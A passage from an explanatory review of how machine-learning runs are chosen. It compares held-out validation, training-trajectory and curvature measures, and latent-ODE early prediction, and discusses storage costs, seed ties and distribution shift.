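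The main drawback of held-out sets is that they leave fewer examples for training. Setting aside 1,000 of 50,000 images removes 2% of the data, which is usually a small loss, but setting aside 1,000 of 2,000 would be a large one. Retraining on all the data after choosing a run recovers those examples, but it produces a new run that nobody has scored. Using the same held-out set to choose among many runs also makes the winner look better than it is, so its final error should be measured on a different set.

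Trajectory measurements use no held-out examples but can require a lot of storage. The loss at each of 100,000 steps takes less than a megabyte. A ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, or 45 megabytes at four bytes each, so saving 100 checkpoints takes 4.5 gigabytes. For a language model with 3 billion weights stored at two bytes each, 100 checkpoints take 600 gigabytes, not including the optimiser's running averages. Researchers can avoid most of this storage by computing a measurement during training, if they know in advance which one they want.

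*Flatness After All?* (2025) compares curvature measures computed on the training data with cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. One measure, roughly the number of directions in which the loss is noticeably curved, had a τ of 0.84 with the gap. But the networks differed in training-set size, step size, batch size and weight decay, so the result doesn't show that the measure can separate runs with the same settings. The measure also needs only the final weights, not the training trajectory.

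### Choosing a run after one epoch

Even with plenty of held-out data, a trajectory could save computing time by showing early which runs to continue. Wiemann and Melchior (2025), in *Optimization as a Dynamical System*, predict the rest of a run from its first epoch. Their model, a latent ODE (ordinary differential equation), takes the training loss, validation accuracy and step size recorded so far. An encoder compresses these into a vector of 20 numbers, z₀, and a small neural network f gives the rate at which the vector changes:

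z(t) = z₀ + ∫ f(z(s), s) ds

where the integral runs from the present to a future time t. A decoder then turns z(t) into a predicted loss, accuracy and step size.

For each of five tasks, Wiemann and Melchior used 100 runs, one for every combination of four step-size schedules, five step sizes and five random seeds. They used the model to predict, from the first epoch of each run, which run would finish with the highest validation accuracy.

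| Network and data | Actual rank of chosen run | Its final accuracy | Best run's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 2nd | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| ResNet18, Fashion-MNIST | 10th | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 4th | 73.8% | 74.1% |
| ResNet34, ImageNet | 2nd | 74.4% | 74.7% |
| Transformer, short stories | 2nd | 57.46% | 57.47% |

These are good choices, but the model uses validation accuracy as an input, so they don't show that training data alone would be enough. Wiemann and Melchior also don't say whether they kept the ranked runs out of the model's training set. If they didn't, the model had already trained on the complete records of the runs whose endings it was predicting.

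They interpret the results as evidence that the model can tell good seeds from bad ones. However, if the best combination of schedule and step size produced the five best runs, picking one of them at random would give an average rank of 3. The model's picks had an average rank of 4. The model seems to have found good settings, but the ranks provide little evidence that it can choose between seeds.

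The method also needs about 100 complete runs before it can make predictions, and it needs a separate model for each combination of network and dataset. It can save time only if a developer plans many more runs of the same kind or already has the records from an earlier search. Wiemann and Melchior describe related work by Ding and colleagues, who also rank settings by extrapolating early training and test curves.

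### When runs tie on held-out data

If two runs tie on 200 held-out examples, the simplest way to separate them is to test them on more. If they still tie on 10,000, any difference in test error is probably too small to matter for most uses, so there is little left to predict from their training trajectories.

*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* has the most direct evidence on this case. It found no correlation between sharpness and the gap in loss across 20 seeds of ResNet-20, a small image network, trained with the same batch size. The number of misclassified test images, out of 10,000, had a standard deviation of only 16, so the difference between two seeds would have a standard deviation of about 23. If each pair had 500 images that only one of the two networks classified correctly, sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 22. The seeds may therefore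 have been equally good, in which case no measurement could have ranked them.

A test with 20 seeds could also have missed a correlation well below 0.6, and sharpness is only one measurement. But more seeds would help only if the test set were large enough to show which runs were really better.

Ties on held-out data matter more when the runs differ in some other way, as in the underspecified models of D'Amour and colleagues. A useful measurement would have to predict that difference, which sharpness failed to do for the BERT classifiers of Andriushchenko and colleagues. The large studies include no comparable test of training speed or early gradient measurements on seeds that tie in this way. The multi-task results are not encouraging, since three measurements failed to explain differences at matched training loss.

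### When the model will face different data

Held-out examples are least reliable when they come from a different source than the inputs the model will face. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* gives the example of a hospital that replaces an imaging device. Cross-validation can't show how a model will handle images from the new device unless the developer anticipated the change and included suitable examples.

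Trajectory measurements have the same problem, because they are also computed on the old data. They could help if they detected a general preference for robust solutions, but that preference would have to suit the particular change in the data. For example, among the CLIP-based classifiers that Andriushchenko and colleagues studied, the flatter ones did worse on sketches and other unusual images.

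*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out a more systematic test of this. It computes Ψ for each measure against the gap on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, then against results on corrupted and perturbed versions of them. A measure could rank networks well on the ordinary images but not on the altered ones. Artificial corruptions are chosen in advance, so success on them would only partly support using a measure for unforeseen changes.

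If the developer can get even a few labelled examples from the new source, testing on them is likely to be more informative. For example, about 20 sentences from the subset on which the BERT classifiers' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% would usually be enough to tell the least accurate classifier from the most accurate.
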